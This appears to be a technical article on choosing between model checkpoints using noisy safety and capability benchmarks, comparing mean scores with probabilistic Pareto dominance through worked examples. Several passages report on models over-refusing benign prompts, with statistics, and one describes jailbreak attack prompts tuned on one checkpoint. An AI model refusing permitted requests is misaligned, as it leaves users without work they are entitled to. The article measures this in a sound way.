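# Choosing Between Model Checkpoints on Noisy Safety and Capability Benchmarks: Probabilistic Pareto Dominance and Mean Scores

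## Checkpoints, benchmark noise and Pareto dominance

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved copy of a machine-learning model to keep or release. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a complete working model that could be released. Developers choose among checkpoints by running each one on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Some benchmarks measure what the model can do and others measure how often it does harm, but both kinds produce noisy results.

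The usual rule is to compare checkpoints' average scores. An alternative is to estimate the probability that one checkpoint beats another on each measure. This approach comes from robust multi-objective optimisation, the study of choosing between options when there are several goals and the measurements are uncertain.

### Many candidates from one run

The number of candidates depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) took a range of finished models and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 per run. Across 75 runs, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. Some of that gap may be luck, since the top-scoring checkpoint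 may just have suited the limited set of questions in the test.

Safety does not necessarily improve in step with capability, so the simpler option of keeping the last checkpoint may not give the safest model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested four small models after each of five passes over their training data. Accuracy rose almost throughout, while harmful responses generally became more frequent in the first two passes and then less frequent. A developer who stopped after the second pass could therefore have kept a model that was both less accurate and more harmful than a later checkpoint.

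The final choice between checkpoints can rest on little evidence. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes such a choice for a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. The last five checkpoints scored within 3 points of one another on an accuracy measure over 100 held-out examples. The team released the checkpoint from step 2,000, partly because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads, and added that a reader going by the published numbers would pick step 2,200.

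### What the metrics measure

A metric is a measured quantity for which we know whether higher or lower values are better. For example, accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) should be high, and the failure rate (the share of responses that a judge marks as harmful or otherwise unacceptable) should be low. The judge can be a person but is often another language model following written instructions.

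Attack success rate is the failure rate on prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of the probability that a specified kind of attack, under specified conditions, elicits a response that is actually undesirable. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and both rates measure them validly. A developer can easily make an invalid comparison by crafting attack prompts through trial and error on one checkpoint and then replaying them on another, because the prompts were tuned only to the first. Counting the best of many attempts against one checkpoint but a single attempt against the other also makes the comparison invalid.

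Another problem with failure rates is that a model that refused every request would score perfectly. The over-refusal rate addresses this. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) defines it as the share of benign prompts that the model refuses, and detects refusals by comparing the opening of each response with a dictionary of stock phrases. The prompts come from benchmarks such as XSTest, which contains safe requests that look risky (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025).

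It is hard for a model to have both a low failure rate and a low over-refusal rate. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but gave a real answer to only 78–84% of the benign prompts. If the developer leaves over-refusal out of the comparison, a checkpoint can score higher on safety just by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

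### Where the noise comes from

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of instability in benchmark scores. Evaluation instability is variation in the measured score of one fixed set of weights. Parameter instability is variation in the weights themselves. Training follows an uneven path, so any single checkpoint may come from a temporarily poor point on it.

With fixed weights, a model's score still depends on which test items the benchmark happens to contain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.

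Random decoding adds to this. A language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) every time. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, the verdict still varied for 5–12% of the prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

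The judge is itself a large source of error. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, keeping the judge model and the definition of harm fixed. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the wordings, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but several in the middle swapped ranks.

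Judges can also be biased. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some checkpoints fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered safety prompts with single letters, and that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless responses as unsafe. A larger test would not remove this bias, because the same judge would score the extra responses.

The training seed affects a model's weights and can therefore affect its benchmark scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned for four passes over the data fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, though random decoding contributed to the difference.

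Scores also drift between neighbouring checkpoints of the same run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of training for models with one billion parameters. They then trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores drifted more over the final checkpoints also tended to vary more between starting weights (R² of 0.82) and between data orders (0.86). Extra training runs are expensive, and a single run already produces late checkpoints, so Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoint scores divided by their mean.

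This measure misses the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Every checkpoint in a run answers the same questions, so, as Wang points out, a plot of scores over training cannot show this noise. One run may lead another at every step on one set of 500 questions and lose on the next set. The two kinds of noise don't always go together. Heineman and colleagues note that some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, have low statistical variability but high drift.

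Averaging reduces both kinds of instability. Wang and colleagues average the weights of recent checkpoints into a single merged model, and they replace the single answer per problem with Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. In one experiment, they ranked 12 small models before and after identical fine-tuning. With one answer per problem, half of all pairs of models changed order, so the first ranking predicted the second no better than chance. With Pass@16, only 22.73% of pairs changed order. Some of that improvement may come from measuring a different ability, since Pass@16 requires one success in 16 tries rather than success on the first. A merged model is also a new candidate that has to be tested for its own failures.

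When a developer chooses between two saved checkpoints, only evaluation noise obscures which is better, because each checkpoint's weights are fixed, even if training reached them by luck. Seed noise matters when the developer wants to know whether the same training recipe would do as well again.

### The mean and its standard error

Suppose a checkpoint answers $n$ questions and scores $s_i$ on question $i$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its mean score is $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The developer wants the mean over the whole pool and has only the mean over the draw. The standard error is the typical distance between the two, and for right-or-wrong scores it is

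$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

When $n$ is large, the interval $\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$ contains the true mean about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

For the gap between two checkpoints that answered separate sets of questions, the squared errors add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

If both checkpoints answered the same questions, Miller recommends computing the difference in their scores on each question. Checkpoints tend to fail on the same hard questions, so this cancels out the shared difficulty. For example, if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the gap.

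This standard error accounts for variation from the choice of questions and from random decoding, but not for a judge's systematic errors. It also assumes that the questions are independent, which is false when several of them concern the same passage. On one such reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

### Dominance and composite scores

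With more than one metric, a checkpoint may lead on some and trail on others. Pareto dominance, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, singles out the pairs in which no such conflict arises. Orient every metric so that higher is better (for safety, use one minus the failure rate) and write $m_j(A)$ for the result of checkpoint A on metric $j$. Then A dominates B if

$$m_j(A) \ge m_j(B) \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad m_j(A) > m_j(B) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

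If neither checkpoint dominates the other, the two are incomparable. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front.

We can check for dominance without deciding how much accuracy a given amount of safety is worth. But often neither checkpoint dominates the other, and this becomes more likely with each added metric. If a separate coin toss decided the leader on each metric, one checkpoint would dominate the other in half of all pairs with two metrics, but in only one pair in 16 with five.

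A composite score, a weighted average of several metrics, can rank any two checkpoints, barring exact ties. Suppose one checkpoint has 72% accuracy and no failures, and another has 75% accuracy and a 2% failure rate. Neither dominates the other, so they are incomparable. With equal weights on accuracy and safety, their composites are 86.0 and 86.5, so the second ranks higher. With three quarters of the weight on safety, they are 93.0 and 92.25, so the first ranks higher. More testing would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the weights. When one checkpoint dominates another, it scores higher on every composite with positive weights.

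"Mean score" can refer to the average over a benchmark's items or to a composite that averages across metrics, so the two are easy to confuse. Averaging over items estimates one quantity, and the estimate improves with more items. A composite sets how much extra accuracy makes up for a given increase in harm, which is a value judgement. A developer can avoid using a composite by averaging over items within each metric and then checking the resulting means for Pareto dominance.

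The choice of measures in a composite score matters as much as their weights. *SLIM* (2026) proposes a model-merging method and ranks it against ten others on a composite whose safety part counts only refusals of harmful prompts. For Llama models, SLIM ranked first but had the highest over-refusal rate of the 11 methods, 16.3%. It dropped to second when the safety part also accounted for over-refusal.

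Overlap between benchmarks can distort the weights without anyone intending it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explain most of the variance between models. A plain average of the eight therefore probably counts some traits several times.

### The running example

The example from here on uses two checkpoints, A and B. Each answers 500 questions and responds to 300 harmful requests. B's questions and requests are a separate draw from the same pools as A's, so the results can't be paired item by item.

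| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 360 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 70% |
| Standard error of accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Failures on harmful requests | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| Failure rate | 0% | 0.67% |

On these point estimates, A dominates B and would also rank higher on any composite of the two metrics with positive weights. But the evidence is thin. The 2-point gap in accuracy is smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points, and only slightly larger than the 1.7 points that separated late checkpoints of a single run on ARC-Challenge.

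A and B differ on safety by only two responses. Near-perfect results like these are common, since models cluster at the ceiling of raw safety metrics, as Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues observe in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. The standard error formula isn't useful for A's failure rate because it gives exactly zero when there are no failures, and 300 clean responses don't prove that A never fails. How sure should the developer be that A is better than B on both metrics?

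## How probabilistic dominance is defined and computed

With probabilistic dominance, the developer computes the probability that checkpoint A scores higher than checkpoint B instead of simply stating that it does. The developer picks a threshold γ, such as 0.75, and treats A as better only if the probability is at least γ. There are two ways to combine the probabilities across several metrics, and they give different answers on the running example.

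### From intervals to arbitrary distributions

Probabilistic dominance comes from work on evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by randomly varying a population of candidates and discarding the worse ones. Such an algorithm makes thousands of comparisons, and noise can lead it to keep a candidate that was only lucky. Two consecutive chapters of a 2001 conference volume proposed using probabilities in these comparisons. Teich (2001), in *Pareto-Front Exploration with Uncertain Objectives*, dealt with objectives (the optimisation literature's word for metrics) whose exact values take too much computation to find, so the designer knows only an interval for each. Teich treated every value in the interval as equally likely and calculated the probability that one candidate dominates another. Hughes (2001), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Ranking with Uncertainty and Noise*, redesigned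 the ranking step for noisy measurements, assuming Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of known size.

Later papers mostly compute the same probability under weaker assumptions. Filomeno Coelho (2015) adapted a first-order reliability method, an approximation that engineers use to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. *Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (Khosravi, Borst and Teich, 2018) used histograms, which can describe noise of any shape. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (Khosravi, Raß and Teich, 2019) replaced the histograms with sorted lists of samples and compared the main methods.

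Karshenas, Bielza and Larrañaga (2014), in *Interval-based ranking in noisy evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, call probabilistic dominance one of the main methods for handling noise, but report considerably better results from their own method, which compares intervals directly.

### The joint rule and the per-metric rule

As before, $m_j(A)$ is checkpoint A's result on metric $j$, with higher values better, but now the result is a random quantity. Let

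$$p_j = \Pr\big(m_j(A) > m_j(B)\big)$$

be the probability that A beats B on metric $j$. The randomness can stand for different things, such as a single response or a repeat of the whole evaluation. This choice changes the value of $p_j$ a great deal, but the formulas stay the same.

The joint rule, which goes back to Teich and Hughes, asks how probable it is that A beats B on all $d$ metrics at once. If the metrics are statistically independent, this is the product

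$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B \text{ on every metric}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_d,$$

and the rule prefers A if the product reaches γ. Independence here means that learning how the comparison came out on one metric would not change the odds on another. Khosravi and colleagues object that this is usually false in engineering, where several objectives depend on the same uncertain inputs. The weight of a part affects both its cost and its strength, for instance, so an error in the weight shifts both.

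Their alternative, the per-metric rule, does not multiply probabilities across metrics. On each metric, A is better if $p_j$, the probability that A beats B, exceeds γ, B is better if the probability that B beats A exceeds γ, and otherwise they count as equal. The rule then applies ordinary Pareto dominance to these results, so A wins if it is better on at least one metric and B is better on none.

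The joint rule is stricter. The probability of winning on every metric can't be higher than the probability of winning on any one of them, so whenever the joint probability exceeds γ, each $p_j$ does too. The converse fails for two reasons. The joint probability can fall below γ even when every $p_j$ exceeds it, because small doubts about each metric add up, and the per-metric rule treats an undecided metric as a draw. Suppose A beats B on capability with probability 0.80 and on safety with probability 0.30, and γ is 0.75. B is safer with probability 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the per-metric rule counts safety as a draw and selects A on capability alone, even though A is probably less safe. Assuming independence, the probability that A wins on both metrics is 0.24, so the joint rule would not select A.

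Dependence between metrics does not by itself force anyone to give up the joint rule. Fieldsend and Everson (2005), in *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, estimate the joint probability without assuming independence. They evaluate each candidate several times, keep all the scores from one evaluation together as a set, and count how often a set from A dominates a set from B:

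$$\Pr(A \text{ dominates } B) \approx \frac{\text{number of pairs in which A's set dominates B's}}{N \times M},$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of evaluations of A and B. The drawback is the cost of repeating the evaluations. If the noise really is independent across metrics, scores from different evaluations can be recombined to make extra sets.

The per-metric rule can be applied to dependent metrics, but it ignores the dependence. In *Center-Outward q-Dominance*, van der Laag, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that summarise each objective separately for losing this information. In one of their examples, one candidate scores either (0, 1) or (1, 0) on two metrics, and another scores either (0, 0) or (1, 1), with both outcomes equally likely for each candidate. Each candidate succeeds half the time on each metric, so the per-metric rule finds no difference between them.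 But a user who needs both successes at once gets them half the time from the second candidate and never from the first.

### Estimating the probability for one metric

Both rules need a value for each $p_j$, except when the joint probability comes directly from sets of scores. To compare the estimators, suppose one checkpoint scores 2, 5 and 9 on some metric and another scores 1, 4 and 6.

The simplest estimator pairs the samples in order, first with first and second with second, and reports the share of pairs that the checkpoint wins. Here the checkpoint wins all three pairs, so the estimate is 1. But if the samples come from unrelated prompts, their order is arbitrary. If the rival's scores are listed as 4, 6, 1, the checkpoint wins only the last pair and the estimate falls to 1/3. The estimate is very unstable with few samples, but Khosravi and colleagues note that the chance of an error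 larger than any fixed size shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows.

Teich's assumption requires only the ends of each range. If one checkpoint's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 9, and another's anywhere from 1 to 6, the first scores higher with probability 0.77.

The Gaussian formula uses means and variances:

$$p = \Phi(g/s), \quad \text{where } g = \mu_A - \mu_B \text{ and } s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

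Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ is a variance, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The two lists have means of 5.33 and 3.67 and sample variances of 12.33 and 6.33, so the formula gives $\Phi(0.386)$, or 0.65. To compare the true averages instead of single scores, Fieldsend and Everson divide each variance by the number of measurements, which gives the squared standard error.

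They also show that a poor estimate of the variance can change the probability of dominance. In their example, each candidate has ten noisy evaluations on two objectives, and the probability is 0.63 with the true variances but 0.56 with variances estimated from the ten evaluations. This is less of a problem for the right-or-wrong scores common in benchmarks, because their variance can be calculated from their mean.

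A histogram sorts the scores into intervals of equal width and treats each score as equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, which avoids assuming a bell curve. When two compared scores share an interval, each side gets half a win. With intervals of width 3, starting from 0, the scores 2 and 1 share an interval, and so do 5 and 4, so two clear wins become half-wins and the estimate is 5/9, or 0.56. Narrower intervals reduce this error but take longer to process.

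The sorted-list method compares every score on one side with every score on the other:

$$p \approx \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,k) \text{ with } a_i > b_k}{N \times M}.$$

Comparing every pair takes $N \times M$ comparisons. Khosravi and colleagues reduce the number by sorting both lists and then moving through them together once. On the example, the method works as follows.

1. Start with 2. It is greater than 1 but not greater than 4, so it wins one pair.
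2. Move to 5. There is no need to check it against 1 again. It is greater than 4 but not greater than 6, so it wins two pairs, for a running total of three.
3. Move to 9. It is greater than 6, the end of the rival's list, so it wins three pairs, for a total of six.

The estimate is 6/9, or 0.67, after five comparisons instead of nine. The difference grows as the lists get longer. Two lists of 500 scores form 250,000 pairs, but the method needs at most 1,000 comparisons after sorting, which takes time proportional to $N \log N$. A reduced version compares about $\sqrt{N}$ evenly spaced entries from each sorted list, or 23 of 500.

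| Method | Assumption about the scores | Estimate for (2, 5, 9) against (1, 4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired samples | none, but depends on the order | 1.00 |
| Uniform | equally likely across the range | 0.77 |
| Sorted lists | none | 0.67 |
| Gaussian | bell curve | 0.65 |
| Histogram, width 3 | equally likely within each interval | 0.56 |

Speed matters in an evolutionary search, which compares candidates repeatedly. It matters less when a developer is choosing between two checkpoints, because they are compared only once and generating the responses takes far more computation than counting pairs. For checkpoints, the sorted-list method is useful mainly because it doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution.

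Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025), in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, apply the same counting to averages. They use the bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment by resampling the existing observations with replacement. Each new sample gives an average for every objective. They then compare pairs of these averages, one from each candidate, and estimate the joint probability as the share of pairs in which one candidate wins on all objectives. This removes Teich's assumption of uniform noise, but a small number of observations limits how many different samples can be drawn, with three measurements allowing only ten.

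### How accurate the estimators are

Khosravi and colleagues tested the estimators on five pairs of known distributions, whose true probability they could compute. Some errors came from a wrong assumption about the distributions' shape and would remain even with unlimited data. The uniform method, which uses the ends of each range, gave 0.500 when the true value was 0.798. The Gaussian formula gave 0.692 when the true value was 0.592, enough to turn a draw into a win at a threshold of 0.65. A histogram with intervals of width 0.1 gave 0.800 when the true value was 0.973, and narrowing the intervals to 0.01 gave 0.968.

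The estimates from the paired and sorted-list methods approach the true value as the number of samples grows, and the sorted-list estimates did so faster in all five cases. The reduced version was noticeably worse only for very small samples. But the uniform and Gaussian methods beat all the others when their assumption about the shape of the distribution was right, because they require estimating less from the data.

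The same authors then tested whether better comparisons lead to better searches. They added uncertainty to six problems from DTLZ, a standard suite of artificial optimisation problems. Each had seven decision variables and three objectives. In one problem, for example, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the objectives and computed sines and cosines from series cut off after a random number of terms. They also used six noisy two-objective problems from ZDT, an older suite.

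The experiments used NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm, with four ways of comparing candidates: reduced sorted lists, histograms, plain means, and a three-stage test that compares ranges, then means, then spread. The two probability methods, sorted lists and histograms, used the per-metric rule with γ set to 0.7. Each run had a population of 25, lasted 400 generations, and evaluated every objective 100 times for each candidate. Each run was repeated ten times.

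On the two ZDT problems whose fronts the paper plots, the three other methods usually got closer to the best front than the comparison of means did, with the sorted lists slightly ahead. This is a little surprising, because closeness was measured using mean values, which the mean rule compares directly. The sorted lists also converged quickly on the two DTLZ problems for which the paper plots progress. But no method was considerably better at finding robust candidates, meaning those with a small distance between their best and worst results. A year earlier, Khosravi, Borst and Teich had reported higher robustness for their histogram method. The later paper explains the lack of a difference by the fact that neither the probability methods nor the mean rule considers spread.

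These results are only weak evidence about choosing between checkpoints. They come from a search that makes thousands of comparisons on smooth artificial functions, where a small advantage in each comparison can add up. The experiments compared four methods but not the joint rule, so they don't show which of the two probability rules is better.

The shape of the noise can also matter more than its size. Budszuhn and colleagues used their bootstrap probability to decide which candidates to measure again, and compared this with other strategies under Gaussian noise and under skewed noise with a lower limit. Measuring each candidate a fixed number of times was best more often than any other strategy under skewed noise (1,614 times), but less often than any other under Gaussian noise (280 times). Failure rates close to zero also have skewed noise with a lower limit, so results from Gaussian test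 problems may not carry over to them.

### Ties

The formulas of Khosravi and colleagues count only strict wins. This makes no difference for a continuous quantity such as response time, because exact ties almost never happen. But benchmark items often have only two outcomes, pass or fail, and then ties are the most common result.

In the running example, A has an accuracy of 72% and B has an accuracy of 70%. If we compare one answer from each, A is right and B wrong with probability 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.216, and B is right and A wrong with probability 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196. They tie in the remaining 58.8% of cases, so the result depends on how the developer counts ties.

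| Treatment of ties | A beats B | B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Not a win for either | 0.216 | 0.196 |
| Half a win for each | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| A full win for both | 0.804 | 0.784 |

At a threshold of 0.75, each checkpoint beats the other in the bottom row. In the top row, it is nearly impossible for either to win, because a checkpoint with 90% accuracy would reach 0.75 only against one with 16.7% accuracy or less. Of the three treatments, only splitting ties makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and a value of 0.5 then means that the checkpoints are equal.

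A developer can also choose how to treat ties without realizing it, by choosing an estimator. Histograms split ties automatically because equal scores share an interval, while the sorted-list method ignores ties. On the same answers, the histogram method would therefore give 0.51 and the sorted-list method 0.216. To split ties with sorted lists, the developer can count A's wins over B, then B's wins over A, and give each side half of the remaining pairs.

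The joint rule multiplies strict-win probabilities, so it also leaves out cases where A ties B on some metrics and wins on the rest. Ordinary Pareto dominance counts these cases. Fieldsend and Everson's estimator does too, because it checks each pair of score sets for ordinary dominance.

### The running example

For the running example, the relevant probabilities are about the checkpoints' true rates on the whole pools of questions and requests, so exact ties don't arise. On capability, A leads by 2 points and the standard error of the gap is 2.87 points. With standard errors in the Gaussian formula, the probability that A is truly more accurate is

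$$\Phi(2/2.87) = \Phi(0.697) \approx 0.757.$$

The Gaussian formula is unreliable on safety because A's estimated standard error is zero, which makes the result of 0.92 too high. The bootstrap has a similar flaw, since every sample redrawn from A's 300 clean responses is also clean. A is ahead in about 87% of the bootstrap comparisons and tied in the rest, so B is never safer.

A Bayesian calculation avoids this. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the developer believed before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After $f$ failures in $n$ responses, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters $f+1$ and $n-f+1$, which gives Beta(1, 301) for A and Beta(3, 299) for B. The chance that A's true failure rate exceeds a given value $x$ is $(1-x)^{301}$. Averaging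 this over the possible values of B's rate gives the chance that A is the less safe of the two, and so

$$\Pr(\text{A has the lower failure rate}) = 1 - \frac{299 \times 300 \times 301}{600 \times 601 \times 602} \approx 0.876.$$

With so few failures, the prior somewhat affects the result. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives about 0.92.

The capability questions and the harmful requests are separate sets of prompts, so multiplying the two probabilities is reasonable. The joint probability is 0.757 × 0.876 ≈ 0.66. At a threshold of 0.75, the per-metric rule selects A because A passes on both metrics, but the joint rule selects neither checkpoint. With the Jeffreys prior, the joint probability rises to 0.70, still below the threshold.

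With one fewer correct answer, A's 0.757 on capability would fall to 0.735 and capability would become a draw, but A would still win the per-metric verdict on safety alone. A could have answered only 341 questions correctly to B's 350 and still have won. The per-metric verdict therefore depends heavily on B's two harmful responses.

If both checkpoints had answered the same questions, pairing their answers would have made the 2-point capability lead stronger evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the gap would shrink to about 2.0 points, and the probability that the capability lead is real would rise to 0.84. The joint probability would be about 0.73, just short of the threshold.

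### More metrics, and metrics that move together

Each extra metric multiplies the joint probability by a number below 1. Five independent metrics with a probability of 0.8 each give a joint probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. To reach a joint probability of 0.75, A needs about 0.87 on each of two metrics, 0.94 on each of five, or 0.97 on each of ten.

A can therefore have a low joint probability without being worse than B. If two checkpoints are equally good, each beats the other on all $d$ metrics with probability $2^{-d}$, assuming independence and no ties. For five metrics, $2^{-5}$ is about 0.03, so a joint probability of 0.33 is roughly ten times what equal checkpoints would get. The probability that B wins on all five is 0.0003. Most of the remaining probability covers mixed results, where each checkpoint wins on at least one metric. A threshold of 0.75 becomes much harder to meet as a developer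 adds benchmarks, even if A is just as far ahead on each one.

The per-metric rule has the opposite weakness and often picks a winner when there is none. Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, are truly equal and the developer estimates the probabilities from large, independent tests. On each metric, the estimated probability that A is better will exceed 0.75 by chance a quarter of the time, and the estimate for B will do so another quarter of the time. With two metrics, the per-metric rule declares one of the checkpoints better 62.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for the joint rule. With five metrics, the per-metric rule does so 41% of the time and the joint rule practically never. A developer who wants few false winners from the per-metric rule needs a threshold well above 0.75.

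Without independence, the individual probabilities only set limits on the joint probability. In the earlier example of five metrics at 0.8 each, the joint probability is 0.8 if A wins on all five in exactly the same cases. It is 0 if A never fails to win on two metrics at once, because the five sets of failures, at 20% each, then cover every case. In the running example, the limits are much closer, at 0.63 and 0.757. The upper limit is just above the threshold, so strong enough dependence could in principle reverse the joint verdict.

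For two equal checkpoints and two metrics with Gaussian errors, the effect of correlation has an exact formula:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins on both}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in A's lead on the two metrics. The probability is 1/4 when ρ is 0, 1/3 when it is 0.5, and 1/6 when it is −0.5.

Such correlated errors can arise when both metrics are computed from the same responses. If a judge scores each response for both harm and helpfulness, a sample that happens to contain many refusals will make a checkpoint look safer and less helpful than it is. The errors are then negatively correlated, and multiplying the probabilities overstates the chance that a checkpoint is better on both metrics.

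The correlation between safety and capability scores across models is different from the correlation between the sampling errors in one checkpoint's safety and capability scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computed a general capability score for each of 22 chat models and correlated it with safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.77 for SafetyBench, −0.86 for WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, and 0.08 for direct harmful requests from HarmBench. These figures describe how real qualities vary across models, which affects how often one checkpoint in a large collection will dominate another. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) finds that dominance is more common when objectives are positively correlated. But when a developer compares two particular checkpoints, a correlation of 0.77 across models doesn't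 mean that a favorable sample of exam questions will come with a favorable sample of harmful requests.

A developer who believes that more capable checkpoints tend to be safer could still include this correlation across models in the prior, so that good capability results also raise the safety estimate. The correlation between errors has to be estimated from the evaluation data. When both metrics use the same prompts, the developer can account for it by bootstrapping the prompts, keeping each prompt's capability and safety scores together, and counting how often A wins on both.

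## What the probability is a probability of

Checkpoint A had a 0.51 chance of beating B on capability when we compared single answers, and a 0.757 chance when we compared the checkpoints' true accuracies. Both numbers are correct, and people write both as P(A beats B), but a different quantity is random in each. The chance that A would win again if the developer repeated the test has the same name and lies between the two.

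### Three quantities with one name

The response-level probability is the chance that one response from A scores higher than one response from B. Users can judge from it which checkpoint is likely to do better on a single prompt. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes the same quantity in psychology, where it is called the "common language effect size" or "probability of superiority". The randomness comes from differences between prompts and from random decoding. A larger test gives a more precise estimate of this probability but doesn't push it towards 0 or 1. As *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* points out, more observations narrow the distribution of an average but not the distribution of the individual values.

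The re-run probability is the chance that A scores higher than B if the developer repeats the whole evaluation. Its value depends on what changes in the repeat. If the questions stay the same, the only noise comes from random decoding. Drawing new questions adds variation from which questions are chosen, and retraining the models would add seed noise. If both checkpoints always gave the same answer to the same question, repeating the test on the same questions would reproduce the result exactly, so the re-run probability would be 1 even if A led only because those questions happened to suit it.

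The posterior probability is the probability, given the data and a prior, that A's true average is higher than B's. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compute it by drawing many accuracies for each checkpoint from its posterior distribution and counting how often A's is higher. The true accuracies are fixed, and the probability describes how unsure the developer is about them because of the noise in one finite test.

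### How they separate on the capability test

For right-or-wrong answers with ties split, the response-level probability depends only on the gap in accuracy:

$$\Pr(\text{A's response beats B's}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy of A} - \text{accuracy of B}}{2}.$$

A's 2-point lead gives 0.51. To reach 0.75, A would need a lead of 50 points.

With a flat prior, the posterior probability is Φ(gap/SE), where SE is the standard error of the gap. SE shrinks as the test grows, so the probability rises. A re-run on the same number of new questions adds its own sampling error to that of the original test, so the re-run probability is Φ(gap/(√2 × SE)).

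Suppose the measured accuracies stay at 72% and 70% as the test gets larger.

| Questions per checkpoint | Response-level | Re-run, new questions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 0.51 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

With 500 questions and a threshold of 0.75, A passes on the posterior probability but fails on the other two probabilities. "The probability that A is better" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies what is random.

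The posterior and re-run probabilities also depend on the prior. In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) calculated both for clinical trials. When a trial's estimated effect is 0.67 standard errors, close to A's 0.70, a flat prior gives a 0.75 probability that the estimate has the right sign and a 0.68 probability that a repeat would show the same sign. A more realistic prior, which they estimated from 45,955 trial results in the Cochrane database of medical reviews, lowered these probabilities to 0.69 and 0.62. Under a flat prior, very large effects are as plausible as small ones, but most effects in medicine are small.

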